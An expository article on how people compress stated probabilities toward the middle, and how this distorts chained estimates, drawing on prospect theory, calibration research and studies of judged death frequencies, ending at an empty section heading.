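# Reluctance to give extreme probabilities and how it distorts chained estimates

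## Probabilities pulled toward the middle, and what chaining does to them

When people state a probability, they often give a number closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. For example, they might say 90% for something almost certain, or 5% for something that happens once in a thousand tries. This pattern is called compression, whatever its cause. One possible cause is extremity aversion, an unwillingness to give answers near the ends of the scale.

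On a single question the harm is often slight, since few decisions depend on the difference between 90% and 97%. It can be much greater when the number goes into a larger calculation. Engineers estimate the chance that a plant fails from the failure rates of its parts, and forecasters estimate the chance of a distant event by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. These are chained estimates, and the numbers that go into them are component probabilities. A chained estimate is conjunctive if it gives the chance that all of several things happen, and disjunctive if it gives the chance that at least one of them does. In both kinds, small errors in the components can add up to a large error in the result.

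However, people who do state extreme probabilities are often wrong, and the research showing this is at least as old and solid as the research on compression.

### Odds, log-odds and calibration

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). For 80% that is ln 4, or about 1.39, and for 20% it is about −1.39. On this scale 50% is zero, and 0% and 100% are infinitely far away in opposite directions.

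Log-odds are useful here because they better reflect the size of differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by only 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.70, because it halves the chance of failure.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of an assessor who says 80% on many occasions. The assessor is well calibrated if 80% of those statements turn out true, overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. A single answer therefore can't be well or badly calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

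Calibration is especially hard to check for answers near 0% or 100%. If a hundred independent events are each correctly given a 1% probability, about one should happen, but more than a third of the time, none will.

Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the experiments of their day and found overconfidence in most tasks, with weather forecasters as the main exception. Overconfidence was worse when people gave ranges for numerical quantities. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

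Overconfidence looks like the reverse of compression. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examines the role of random error in producing this apparent contradiction. Which pattern appears can depend on how the researcher sorts the answers. If a forecaster faces equal numbers of events with true chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, the forecaster might name the right figure three times in four and otherwise pick one of the two wrong ones at random. Sorted by true chance, the events at 90% receive an average answer of 75%, which is compression. But when the same answers are sorted by what the forecaster said, only 75% of the events given a 90% chance happen, which is overconfidence. Finding either pattern therefore does not refute the other, though this kind of noise may not account for all the overconfidence on record.

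### The two rules for combining probabilities

The chance that several things all happen follows from the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The words "given A" mean that each later probability in the chain must assume the earlier events happened. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of passing each of three exams, considered separately. Someone who passes the first is probably a good student, so the chance of passing the second, given a pass in the first, might be 85%, and the chance of passing the third, given both, 90%. The chance of three passes is then 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 54%. Multiplying the three separate 70% figures gives 34%. That mistake is separate from compression, but it can push a conjunctive estimate in the same direction, and the two are hard to tell apart from the final number alone.

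For "at least one", the easy route is to work out the chance of none and subtract:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

When events are independent, meaning that none of them changes the chances of the others, the probability that none happens is the product of their individual probabilities of not happening. For example, the probability of rolling at least one six with two dice is 1 − (5/6 × 5/6), or about 31%.

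### Ten likely steps and ten unlikely failures

A simple model of compression multiplies the log-odds by a constant:

stated log-odds = g × true log-odds

When g is 1, the answers are accurate. When g is between 0 and 1, every answer moves toward 50%. The crossover point is the probability that compression leaves unchanged, which here is 50%. Psychologists have long used models of this family. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe the general version, in which perceived log-odds are a linear function of true log-odds. They call it descriptive because it captures the shape of the distortion without explaining it.

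This example uses g = 0.7, an illustrative value that doesn't come from any experiment. A true probability of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 2.06, which is a probability of 88.7%. In the same way, a true probability of 1% becomes 3.9%.

Suppose that a project needs ten steps to succeed, and that each has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones went well. The true chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A forecaster who puts 88.7% on each step arrives at about 30%. An error of about six percentage points per step halves the final estimate because it more than doubles the chance of failure at each step, from 5% to 11.3%.

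The second example is a machine with ten independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the forecaster instead gives each part a 3.9% chance of failing, the result is about 32%. The forecaster looks like an alarmist here, but like a pessimist about projects, or perhaps a sceptic, in the first example.

Underestimating a conjunction of likely events and overestimating the chance of at least one failure are the same error. If each of ten parts has a 99% chance of working, the true chance that none fails is 90.4%. Compression turns each 99% into 96.1%, and ten of those multiply to about 68%. Subtracting from 100%, the forecaster puts the chance of at least one failure at about 32%, when it is 9.6%.

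The number of parts, which the analyst usually chooses, matters as well as the size of g. The table shows the project with a true 60% chance split into different numbers of equal steps, always with g = 0.7.

| Number of steps | True chance of each step | Stated chance of each step | Chained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 57% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 88.7% | 30% |
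| 20 | 97.5% | 92.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 97.6% | 8% |

Every row describes the same project. When the steps are finer, each one is more certain, so its probability is closer to 1, where compression multiplies the chance of failure by a larger factor. With enough steps, the estimate becomes arbitrarily close to zero. This effect contributes to what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is reaching a small probability by listing many stages and multiplying badly judged numbers. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists the habit of giving middling probabilities among the fallacy's causes.

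The same effect works in reverse for risks. A forecaster with g = 0.7 who estimates the machine's 9.6% risk as a single question answers 17%. If the forecaster instead splits the risk into a hundred equal parts of about 0.1% each and combines the estimates for each part, the result is 55%.

### Unlikely steps, and chains that mix likely with unlikely

Compression can make conjunctive estimates too high as well as too low. Suppose an outcome needs three steps with a 10% chance each, so its true chance is 0.1%. Compression raises each 10% to 17.7%, so the estimate for all three is 0.55%, more than five times the true chance.

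Compression makes a chained estimate too low when every component lies above the crossover point, and too high when every component lies below it. This holds for both conjunctive and disjunctive estimates, because raising or lowering any component moves the chance that all of the events happen, and the chance that at least one does, in the same direction.

In these one-sided cases, the structure changes the size of the error. Compression halves the joint probability of ten likely steps. But when three events each have a 90% chance, it lowers the chance that at least one happens only from 99.9% to 99.4%. Hardly anyone would notice, unless they cared about the chance that none of the three happens, which rises from 0.1% to 0.55%.

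When some components are above the crossover and others are below it, their errors go in opposite directions, and whether the combined estimate is too high or too low can depend on how the components are combined. Suppose two independent events have chances of 95% and 10%. Compression raises the estimated chance that both happen from 9.5% to 15.7%, but lowers the estimated chance that at least one happens from 95.5% to 90.7%.

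The ratio of a conjunctive estimate to the true joint probability is the product of the ratios of each stated component to its true value. Compression multiplies a 10% step by about 1.77 and a 95% step by about 0.93, so it takes roughly eight of the likely steps to offset one unlikely step. One 10% step with four 95% steps has a true joint probability of 8.1% and a compressed one of 10.9%. With twelve 95% steps, the figures are 5.4% and 4.2%. With eight, they are 6.6% and 6.8%, so the chained estimate is nearly right although every component is wrong, which makes an accurate total poor evidence that the components were sound.

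The crossover need not be 50%. Moving it to another probability c means adding (1−g) times the log-odds of c to the formula. With g = 0.7, a true 40% becomes 43% if the crossover is at 50%, but 35% if it is at 25%, so the same component pushes the total up in the first case and down in the second. Predicting the direction of the error in a real chained estimate therefore requires some idea of where the crossover lies.

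### Beliefs, answers and decision weights

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found the same flattened curve in choices between gambles, in beliefs about which of two states of the world a piece of evidence pointed to, and in forecasts of economic variables. The curve was too high at the low end and too low at the high end, and in all three settings it was flatter among people who said they were unsure of their own decision. It is reasonable to guess that the three results share a mechanism, but the vertical axis does not measure the same kind of quantity in all three, and only some of these quantities belong in a chained estimate.

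A person with a compressed belief is mistaken about how likely something is. For example, they think that a part with a 1% chance of failing has a 4% chance, and they will say so if asked and plan accordingly.

Someone with a sound belief can still report a probability too close to the middle. An engineer who is 99% sure may write 95% because 99% looks reckless, or because the form of the question pulled the answer toward the middle. Zihlmann (2026) tested the second possibility in *Compressed Beliefs*. In one experiment, 101 participants estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four, where the average chance has to be 25%. Some divided 100% between "first" and "not first" and gave themselves a 38% chance of ranking first, on average. The others divided 100% among all four ranks and gave first place 22%. Both groups had the same financial incentives for accuracy. The form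 of the question also changed the answers of people betting on sports matches and members of a German central bank survey panel.

Zihlmann's explanation is that people report a mixture of what they believe and a default, where the default gives every category on offer an equal share: 50% with two categories, 25% with four. If α is the weight on the default, then

answer = (1−α) × belief + α × default

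In the ranking experiment, the default moved by 25 points and the answers by 16, which puts α, the weight on the default, at about 0.64. Either group's average answer then implies a belief of about 17%, so the people who answered 38% and looked overconfident may have underestimated themselves. This inference assumes that α is the same, on average, under both forms of the question. The gap between 22% and 38% does not depend on that assumption, and is enough to make it hard to take stated probabilities at face value. Forecasters who build chained estimates usually ask a yes-or-no question at every step, which on this account draws each answer toward 50%.

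This mixture distorts probabilities near 0% and 100% more than the log-odds formula does. With a 30% weight on a default of 50%, a true 1% becomes 15.7% instead of 3.9%. Chaining ten such failures then gives an estimate of 82% instead of about 32%. The two formulas barely differ near 50%, so data from the middle of the scale cannot show which to use for rare events. Tong and colleagues offer one reason to prefer something closer to log-odds, which is that the classic curve shows no distortion at exactly 0% and 100%, where a pull away from the ends of the scale should be strongest. They also reanalysed 86 people's estimates of the percentage of dots in a display that were a given colour. Models that attributed the distortion only to that inward pull fitted the estimates worse than models in which the mind also registers some probabilities more finely than others. At least in that task, some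 of the compression seems to arise before the person chooses an answer.

A decision weight is the weight that a stated chance receives in a choice, and it need not be a belief. Someone who pays $4 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 may know that the chance is 1%. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, separate beliefs from decision weights by having people judge the probability of events and put a value on bets on those events. Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, likewise use a two-stage model in which a person first judges an event's probability and then gives that judgment a weight in the choice.

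Both belief and weighting can distort a probability, and under the log-odds formula their values of g multiply. If each has a g of 0.7, the combined value is 0.49, and a true chance of 1% affects the person's choice as a 9.5% chance would. The person believes the chance is 3.9%, so an analyst who infers 9.5% from the choice and uses it in a chained estimate overstates even the person's belief.

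## Choices between gambles with stated chances

Most of the evidence on decision weights comes from gambles whose chances the experimenter states. A participant might learn that a ticket has a 1% chance of winning $200, then name a price for it or choose between the ticket and a sure amount. The participant doesn't have to estimate a probability, so any distortion must arise between reading the number and making the choice.

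### From a price to a weight

The expected value of a ticket is its average payout, which is $2 for a 1% chance of $200. In Preston and Baratta (1948), *An Experimental Study of the Auction-Value of an Uncertain Outcome*, players bid play money against each other for stated chances of winning a prize. Chances of 5% or less sold for more than their expected value, and chances of 25% or more sold for less, with the switch near 20%. The highest bidder sets the price at an auction, which might explain why small chances sold for too much, but it can't explain why large chances sold for too little. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, counts this among several early experiments in which psychologists showed that people distort even simple stated chances. Economists mostly ignored the finding until the 1970s.

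A low price has another possible explanation, though. Suppose someone will pay at most $36 for an even chance of $100. They may treat the 50% chance as if it were 36%, or they may take it at face value but care less about the second $50 than about the first. Economists call the personal value of an amount of money its utility. If utility grows as the amount raised to the power 0.68, then $36 has half the utility of $100, which explains the price without any distortion of the chance. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, recognized that a researcher can explain the same choices either by assuming that people take chances at face value and computing their utilities, or by assuming that utility is proportional to money and computing their subjective probabilities. Preston and Baratta had made the second assumption without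 testing it.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky used pairs of choices in which utility cancels out. Of 95 participants, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both chances were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

Let v be the value of a prize and w the weight of a chance, with a weight of 1 for certainty. The majority's first choice requires that

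v(3,000) / v(4,000) > w(80%)

and its second choice requires that

v(3,000) / v(4,000) < w(20%) / w(25%)

Together these mean that w(80%) is smaller than w(20%)/w(25%). If weights equaled the stated chances, both would be 0.8. No utility curve can remove the discrepancy, because the ratio of utilities is the same in both lines. Dropping from certainty to 80% takes away more of a prize's appeal than dropping from 25% to 20% does, even though both cut the chance by a fifth.

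In the same paper's questions about very small chances, 72% of participants preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, and 83% preferred losing 5 for sure to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. People who give too much weight to tiny chances would make both choices, which may be why some people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

### The 1992 estimates

Later writers usually cite the numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students with no training in decision theory and paid each of them $25 for three one-hour sessions, regardless of their choices. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven more closely spaced amounts then narrowed the range in which the student switched, and the researchers took the middle of that range as the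 price of the gamble. The main set had 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses.

Of the 25 students, 22 showed the same fourfold pattern in their choices. They took risks for small chances of a gain and avoided them when a gain was likely. With losses, they avoided risks when the chance of a loss was small and took them when a loss was likely. Individual answers were noisy, however. When students priced the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between the two sets of prices averaged only 0.55.

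To describe the weights, Tversky and Kahneman used a formula with a single exponent, γ:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the stated chance. They fitted γ separately for each student, along with a curve for the value of money, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.994. Their sum is 1.054, which raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives a weight of 5.5%. For a 99% chance, the numerator is 0.994 and the weight is 91.2%. A 50% chance gets a weight of 42%, and the weight goes from above the stated chance to below it at about 34%. The curve for losses is a little straighter, with weights of 4.0% and 94.5% for chances of 1% and 99%.

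The students' median prices provide a check on the formula. The median value curve for gains raises an amount of money to the power 0.88, so dividing a price by the prize and raising the result to the same power gives the weight that the price implies.

| Stated chance | Prize | Median price | Weight implied by the price | Weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $10 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
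| 1% | $400 | $12 | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 5% | $100 | $14 | 17.7% | 13.2% |
| 50% | $100 | $36 | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| 95% | $100 | $78 | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| 99% | $200 | $188 | 94.7% | 91.2% |
| 99% | $400 | $377 | 94.9% | 91.2% |

The formula fits the students' choices well at 50% and 95%, but it exaggerates how much they underweighted a 99% chance. They treated it like a chance of about 95%, while the formula gives 91%. Tversky and Kahneman called the fit reasonably good only between 5% and 95%, so the often-quoted figures for 1% and 99% fall outside that range. They also warned that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether, which no smooth curve can capture.

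Other formulas fit the middle of the scale about as well but differ at the ends. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998), proposed w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), which crosses over at 37%. With α at 0.65, it gives 1% a weight of 6.7% and 99% a weight of 95.1%, so it is closer to what the students did at the top of the scale.

Gonzalez and Wu, in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), used a straight line in log-odds, like the compression formula above but with a crossover that can move. Ten psychology graduate students each priced 165 gambles. The median data gave a slope g of 0.44 and a crossover of about 39%, which means weights of 9% for a 1% chance and 85% for a 99% chance. The differences among the ten students are more important. Some had nearly straight curves, while others barely distinguished one middling chance from another. The height of the curves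 also varied separately from their slope, so two people who were equally insensitive to changes in the odds could still differ in how much they liked to gamble. Correcting one person's choices with the group's median curve could therefore easily make them worse.

### Events without a stated chance

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone is told the chances. For such cases, Fox and Tversky put the person's own judged probability in place of the stated chance:

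weight of an event = w(judged probability)

They tested this on basketball fans, who priced bets on the 1995 professional playoffs and judged each team's chance of winning. Only one of the eight remaining teams could win, but the fans' probabilities for them added up to more than 200%, and their prices for the eight bets added up to more than the prize. A second study covered the movement of economic indicators in a simulated economy.

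The basketball prices show why decision weights are not beliefs. If a fan correctly gives each of eight equally matched teams a 12.5% chance, the 1992 formula gives each chance a weight of about 21%, and the eight weights total 166%. An analyst who saw only this fan's prices and read them as probabilities would wrongly conclude that the fan's beliefs were inconsistent. The real fans' beliefs were inconsistent, but only their stated probabilities show this. Their prices reflect both an error of judgment and an attitude to gambling, and the prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

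Experimenters can remove the weighting with a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They look for a lottery that the person finds exactly as attractive as the bet, instead of asking what the bet is worth in dollars. If a fan is indifferent between getting $100 if Chicago wins and getting $100 if a red ball is drawn from a box with 30% red balls, the fan's probability for Chicago should be 30%, because w affects a 30% chance the same way in both gambles.

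People don't choose between a bet on their own judgment and a lottery by the chances alone. Heath and Tversky (1991) had participants answer questions, state their confidence, and then choose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Where participants felt knowledgeable, they preferred to bet on their own answer and would pay a premium to do so. An expert who is 70% confident may therefore value the bet the same as a lottery with a better than 70% chance of winning, while someone who knows little about the subject may match it to a lottery with a worse chance. Asking for the probability directly avoids this problem, though it has other faults.

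### Where the curve fails to appear

The curve is common in experiments with one-prize gambles, but many people don't have it. In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper sorted students in Zurich and Beijing by their choices, placing about 80% in a group with clearly curved weights and about 20% in a group that weighted chances nearly as stated. Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor ran experiments with poor participants in Ethiopia, India and Uganda. In *Choice under Uncertainty* (2010), they estimated that just over half behaved as expected utility theory predicts, weighting each outcome by its stated chance. These proportions depend partly on the statistical model, but they show that the median curve isn't universal.

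Michael Birnbaum's *New Paradoxes of Risky Decision Making* (2008) raises a more basic objection, based on gambles with three prizes. In the 1992 theory, the weight of the best prize is w of its chance, and the weight of the middle prize is w of the chance of getting at least the middle prize, minus w of the chance of getting the best. If the three prizes are equally likely, the best gets a weight of 34%, the middle 18% and the worst 49%, so the middle prize should matter least. But when Birnbaum varied the prizes one at a time, the middle prize mattered more than the best. His own model gives more weight to worse outcomes and can still reproduce the usual prices for one-prize gambles. So the curve may be the wrong explanation for those prices, even if the data are sound.

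The results also change when people learn the chances by trying the gambles. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered a 10% chance of 32 points against a sure 3 points. Of the participants who read a description of the options, 48% took the gamble. Others weren't told the chances but could sample both options as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Only 20% of this group took the gamble, as if the rare prize were less likely than it was.

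Small samples explain much of this. The median participant sampled about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per option, and someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. People in such cases err because they lack information, and a weighting function isn't needed to explain the error.

Barron and Yechiam, in *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events and the Contingent Recency Effect* (2009), asked people to make repeated choices and to estimate how likely the rare outcome was. The same people overestimated the rare outcome's probability but chose as if it were less likely than it was. This was partly because, after a rare event, they judged another one less likely but chose as if it were more likely. An analyst who inferred these people's beliefs from their choices would therefore wrongly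 conclude that they underestimated the rare outcome's probability.

### Whether the curve is a mistake

Prospect theory describes the curve but doesn't settle whether people who follow it are confused or have unusual tastes. Enke and Graeber argue for something close to confusion. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, they define cognitive uncertainty as people's doubt about which decision is best for them, given their preferences. On this account, someone who can't work out what a 90% chance of $20 is worth starts from an intermediate answer and adjusts too little. In a summary of their work, they give the example of President Obama. In April 2011, intelligence officers told him that the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound in Pakistan was somewhere from 30% to 95%. He answered, "This is 50:50", which Enke and Graeber take to mean "I don't know".

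Doubt and flatter curves could be linked only because people who are bad with numbers both doubt themselves and answer badly. To test this, Enke and Graeber also made some of the problems more complex. Participants became less sure of their decisions, and their choices responded less to the stated chances. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also report experiments that shifted the default answer. These results are fairly strong evidence that doubt, or whatever produces it, causes some of the compression, but they don't show that doubt causes all of it.

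In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked participants to value ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors", such as a certain payment of 10% of $25. That mirror is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's taste for risk. But participants priced the mirrors much as they priced the lotteries, overvaluing those with small percentages and undervaluing those with large ones. People who showed this pattern most strongly in one task tended to show it in the other. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is error caused by complexity.

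Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed the data in their comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* and attributed the pattern to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and they gave very noisy answers, choosing plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the other quarter, the median price of a mirror no longer followed the curve. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the mean for that quarter still follows the pattern, and that the median summarises these data badly.

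A small calculation shows how the mean and the median can differ. Suppose four people in five know the mirror is worth $2.50, and the fifth names a random price between $0 and $25. The median price is near $2.50, but the random prices average $12.50 and raise the mean to $4.50, or 18% of the prize. For a mirror that pays 90% of $25, the same mix of answers lowers the mean to 82%. Errors near the end of a scale have more room on one side than on the other, so a minority of guessers can pull the average toward the middle even when most people answer correctly. Whether to call this measurement error or a real effect of complexity is partly a question of terminology. The average will be compressed in either case, which matters to anyone who averages the answers of many forecasters.

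If Oprea is right about the mirrors, people still follow the curve when they face real lotteries, but the explanation changes, and so does the case for correcting them. The most recent evidence suggests that whether to correct them is a harder question than either side had assumed. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of telling a mistake from a preference: documenting a specific misconception, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and looking for the same pattern in a related task that has a right answer, as Oprea did. For risky choices, the three methods identified different choices as mistakes. In their note on that paper, Enke and Graeber accept that cognitive uncertainty can have several origins. Someone may be unsure how to combine the parts of a problem, or unsure what they want. Only the first looks like an error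 that better arithmetic could fix.

### Decision weights in a chained estimate

If the 1992 curve is taken as a measure of how far people compress probabilities, its effect on a chained estimate depends on whether it is applied to each component's chance of failing or its chance of working. For the machine with ten independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, replacing 1% with the curve's 5.5% raises the chance of at least one failure from 9.6% to 43%. If the curve is applied instead to each part's 99% chance of working, 99% becomes 91.2%, so the chance that all ten work is 40% and the chance of at least one failure is 60%.

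The two routes disagree because the weights for "fails" and "works" add up to 96.7%. Decision weights don't have to add up to 100% as probabilities do, so they can't be used in the rules for combining probabilities. The second route is also sensitive to small differences at the ends of the curve, where the data are thinnest. If the analyst uses the 95% that the students' prices imply for a 99% chance, instead of the formula's 91.2%, the second route gives about 40% instead of 60%, because the difference compounds over ten multiplications.

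Participants in the lottery experiments are told the chances, so they have no mistaken beliefs about them, whereas a forecaster's errors arise in estimating the chances. The overpricing of long shots at the racetrack could arise because bettors misjudge the horses or because they just like long odds.

Enke and Graeber found that doubt also flattens stated beliefs and economic forecasts, which is the result in this research closest to a forecaster's situation. If that carries over to chained estimates, compression should be worst at the steps the forecaster feels least able to reason about, and a single value of g for the whole chain would be wrong. Random error in judged probabilities could produce a similar pattern, and some of those steps may really have a chance close to 50%. A forecaster's self-reported doubt would therefore be a reason to look again at a step, but would not justify pushing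 its probability toward 0% or 100%.

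## Estimates of how often people die of different causes

Causes of death are a good test of how well people estimate probabilities they haven't been told. Official statistics give the right answers, which range from about one death a year to hundreds of thousands.

### From botulism to heart disease

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon, how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows the geometric mean of the answers for some of the causes. Geometric means average the logarithms of the answers, so a few enormous answers don't swamp the rest.

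| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, road-accident group | Average estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

On average, the road-accident group overestimated every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated every cause that killed more. Its figure for botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, was about 190 times too high, and its figure for heart disease was about 28 times too low. The electrocution group mostly gave lower numbers and switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 250 deaths a year, with some exceptions.

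The estimates are compressed toward a crossover point among the numbers on the list, not toward 50%. In a country of about 205 million people, 800 deaths a year is a risk of about four in a million. Heart disease killed about 0.36% of the population each year, so a pull toward 50% would have made the estimates too high, but the average estimate amounts to about 0.01%. The crossover point was lower for the group with the lower reference figure. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this is partly anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little.

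The location of the crossover matters when someone adds the estimates up. The chance of dying from any of several causes is a disjunctive estimate, and because these statistics assign each death to only one cause, it is the sum of the separate chances. The seven rarest causes that killed anyone, from vitamin poisoning to polio, together killed 54 people a year. The road-accident group's averages for them add up to 1,689, which is 31 times too high. Cancer, heart disease and stroke together killed about 1,275,000 people a year, and the group's averages for those add up to about 84,000, which is 15 times too low. The two totals are wrong in opposite directions even though all ten probabilities are far below 50%.

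In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and by how many times. The students' average ratios grew roughly as the true ratio raised to the power 0.57, and the League members' grew roughly as the true ratio to the power 0.70. For events this rare, the ratio of two probabilities is almost the same as the ratio of their odds, so these exponents correspond to g in the compression formula. A true ratio of 1,000 to 1 became about 72 to 1 for the students and 256 to 1 for the League members.

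Other errors had little to do with size. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but 80% of the students thought accidents killed more. The researchers also measured how far each pair lay from the group's general trend. The students' deviations had a correlation of 0.90 with the League members', so the two groups evidently shared many misconceptions.

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed some of these errors to news coverage, which favors dramatic deaths. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked this against later data from Germany and Switzerland. Dramatic causes got more than their share of coverage in all three countries, but only the original American participants overestimated them. Deaths that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur compared the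 ranking of the causes, not the amounts, so this result doesn't count against compression. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found compression again when they gave 45 German participants the same list of causes. Paying half of them more for accurate answers made no difference.

### Certain and wrong

A year before the study of death frequencies, three of the same researchers published a result that seems to show the opposite. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose the more frequent of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 should be wrong about once in a thousand answers, but answers given at those odds were right only 81 to 88% of the time, depending on the experiment. Answers given at 1,000,000 to 1 were right 90 to 96% of the time,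 which would justify odds of between 9 to 1 and 24 to 1.

People might write "1,000,000 to 1" without a clear idea of what it means, so the researchers gave one group a lecture on probabilities and odds beforehand. The group was still overconfident. The researchers also offered participants a gamble that would have been favorable if their high odds had been accurate, and most agreed to play.

Suppose someone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that each of their answers is right, and stakes $50 to win $1 on each. They expect to gain about 95 cents per answer. If they are right 85% of the time, they lose an average of $6.65 per answer.

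### How both findings can hold

The two studies asked about different quantities, so the same person can compress the frequencies of deaths and be overconfident about their order. Someone who thinks that heart disease kills 25,900 people and botulism 379 has shrunk the true ratio of 369,000 to 1 down to 68 to 1, but can still be justifiably certain that heart disease kills more. That person can also be just as certain that accidents kill more people than strokes, and be wrong.

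The sorting effect that Erev and colleagues described can also produce both patterns from a single set of answers. Suppose someone judges 2,000 pairs of causes. They know half the answers, with a 99.9% chance of being right, and can only guess the rest. Ideally they would give odds of 1,000 to 1 on the pairs they know and even odds on the guesses, but 30% of the time they mix the two up.

| | Gives 1,000 to 1 | Gives even odds |
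|---|---|---|
| Pairs they know | 700 answers, 699 right | 300 answers, 300 right |
| Pairs they guess | 300 answers, 150 right | 700 answers, 350 right |

This person looks underconfident in the top row, because their average stated probability for the pairs they know is 85% and they get 99.9% of them right. They look overconfident in the left-hand column, because only 849 of the 1,000 answers they gave at 1,000 to 1 are right. That accuracy of about 85% is within the range that Fischhoff and his coauthors found.

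The example assumes a great deal of error, though, since the person has to mistake a pure guess for near-certainty three times in ten. Random mix-ups also wouldn't lead most of the students to the same wrong answer about strokes and accidents, so some of the overconfidence probably comes from widely shared false beliefs. Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence as a by-product of random error use the word to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain. Brenner (2000) also criticized Erev and colleagues in *Should Observed Overconfidence Be Dismissed as a Statistical Artifact?*, and they replied the same year. The cause of the error matters little to someone who has relied on a 1,000-to-1 assurance.

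Hertwig and colleagues found the same reversal in their German death estimates. Their fitted curves imply that participants typically estimated about 45 deaths a year for a cause that killed 10 people. But when they estimated 10, the cause had typically killed about 61. For causes that killed 100,000 people, they estimated about 18,000, but when they estimated 100,000, the actual number was typically about 56,000.

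When one person estimates 10 deaths from a cause, the best guess at the true number is about six times higher. An analyst who recalls that people overestimate rare causes might lower the estimate instead. Compression describes how people estimate events of a known frequency, but the analyst has only the estimate and must infer the frequency from it.

Averaging the estimates cancels out much of the random error. In the American data, the pattern remains when the causes are sorted by the road-accident group's average estimates instead of by the true figures. The group overestimated all twelve causes with the lowest average estimates and underestimated all sixteen with the highest, excluding road accidents. Sorting by the true figures therefore can't explain all of the compression. Hertwig and colleagues similarly conclude that random error accounts for a substantial part of the pattern in their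 own data, but not all of it, because their two curves aren't the mirror images that random error alone would produce.

Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) also argue that the seemingly contradictory findings about rare events are compatible. They attribute overestimation and overconfidence in judgments, and overweighting and underweighting in choices, to two separate sources of error.

### Misread memories

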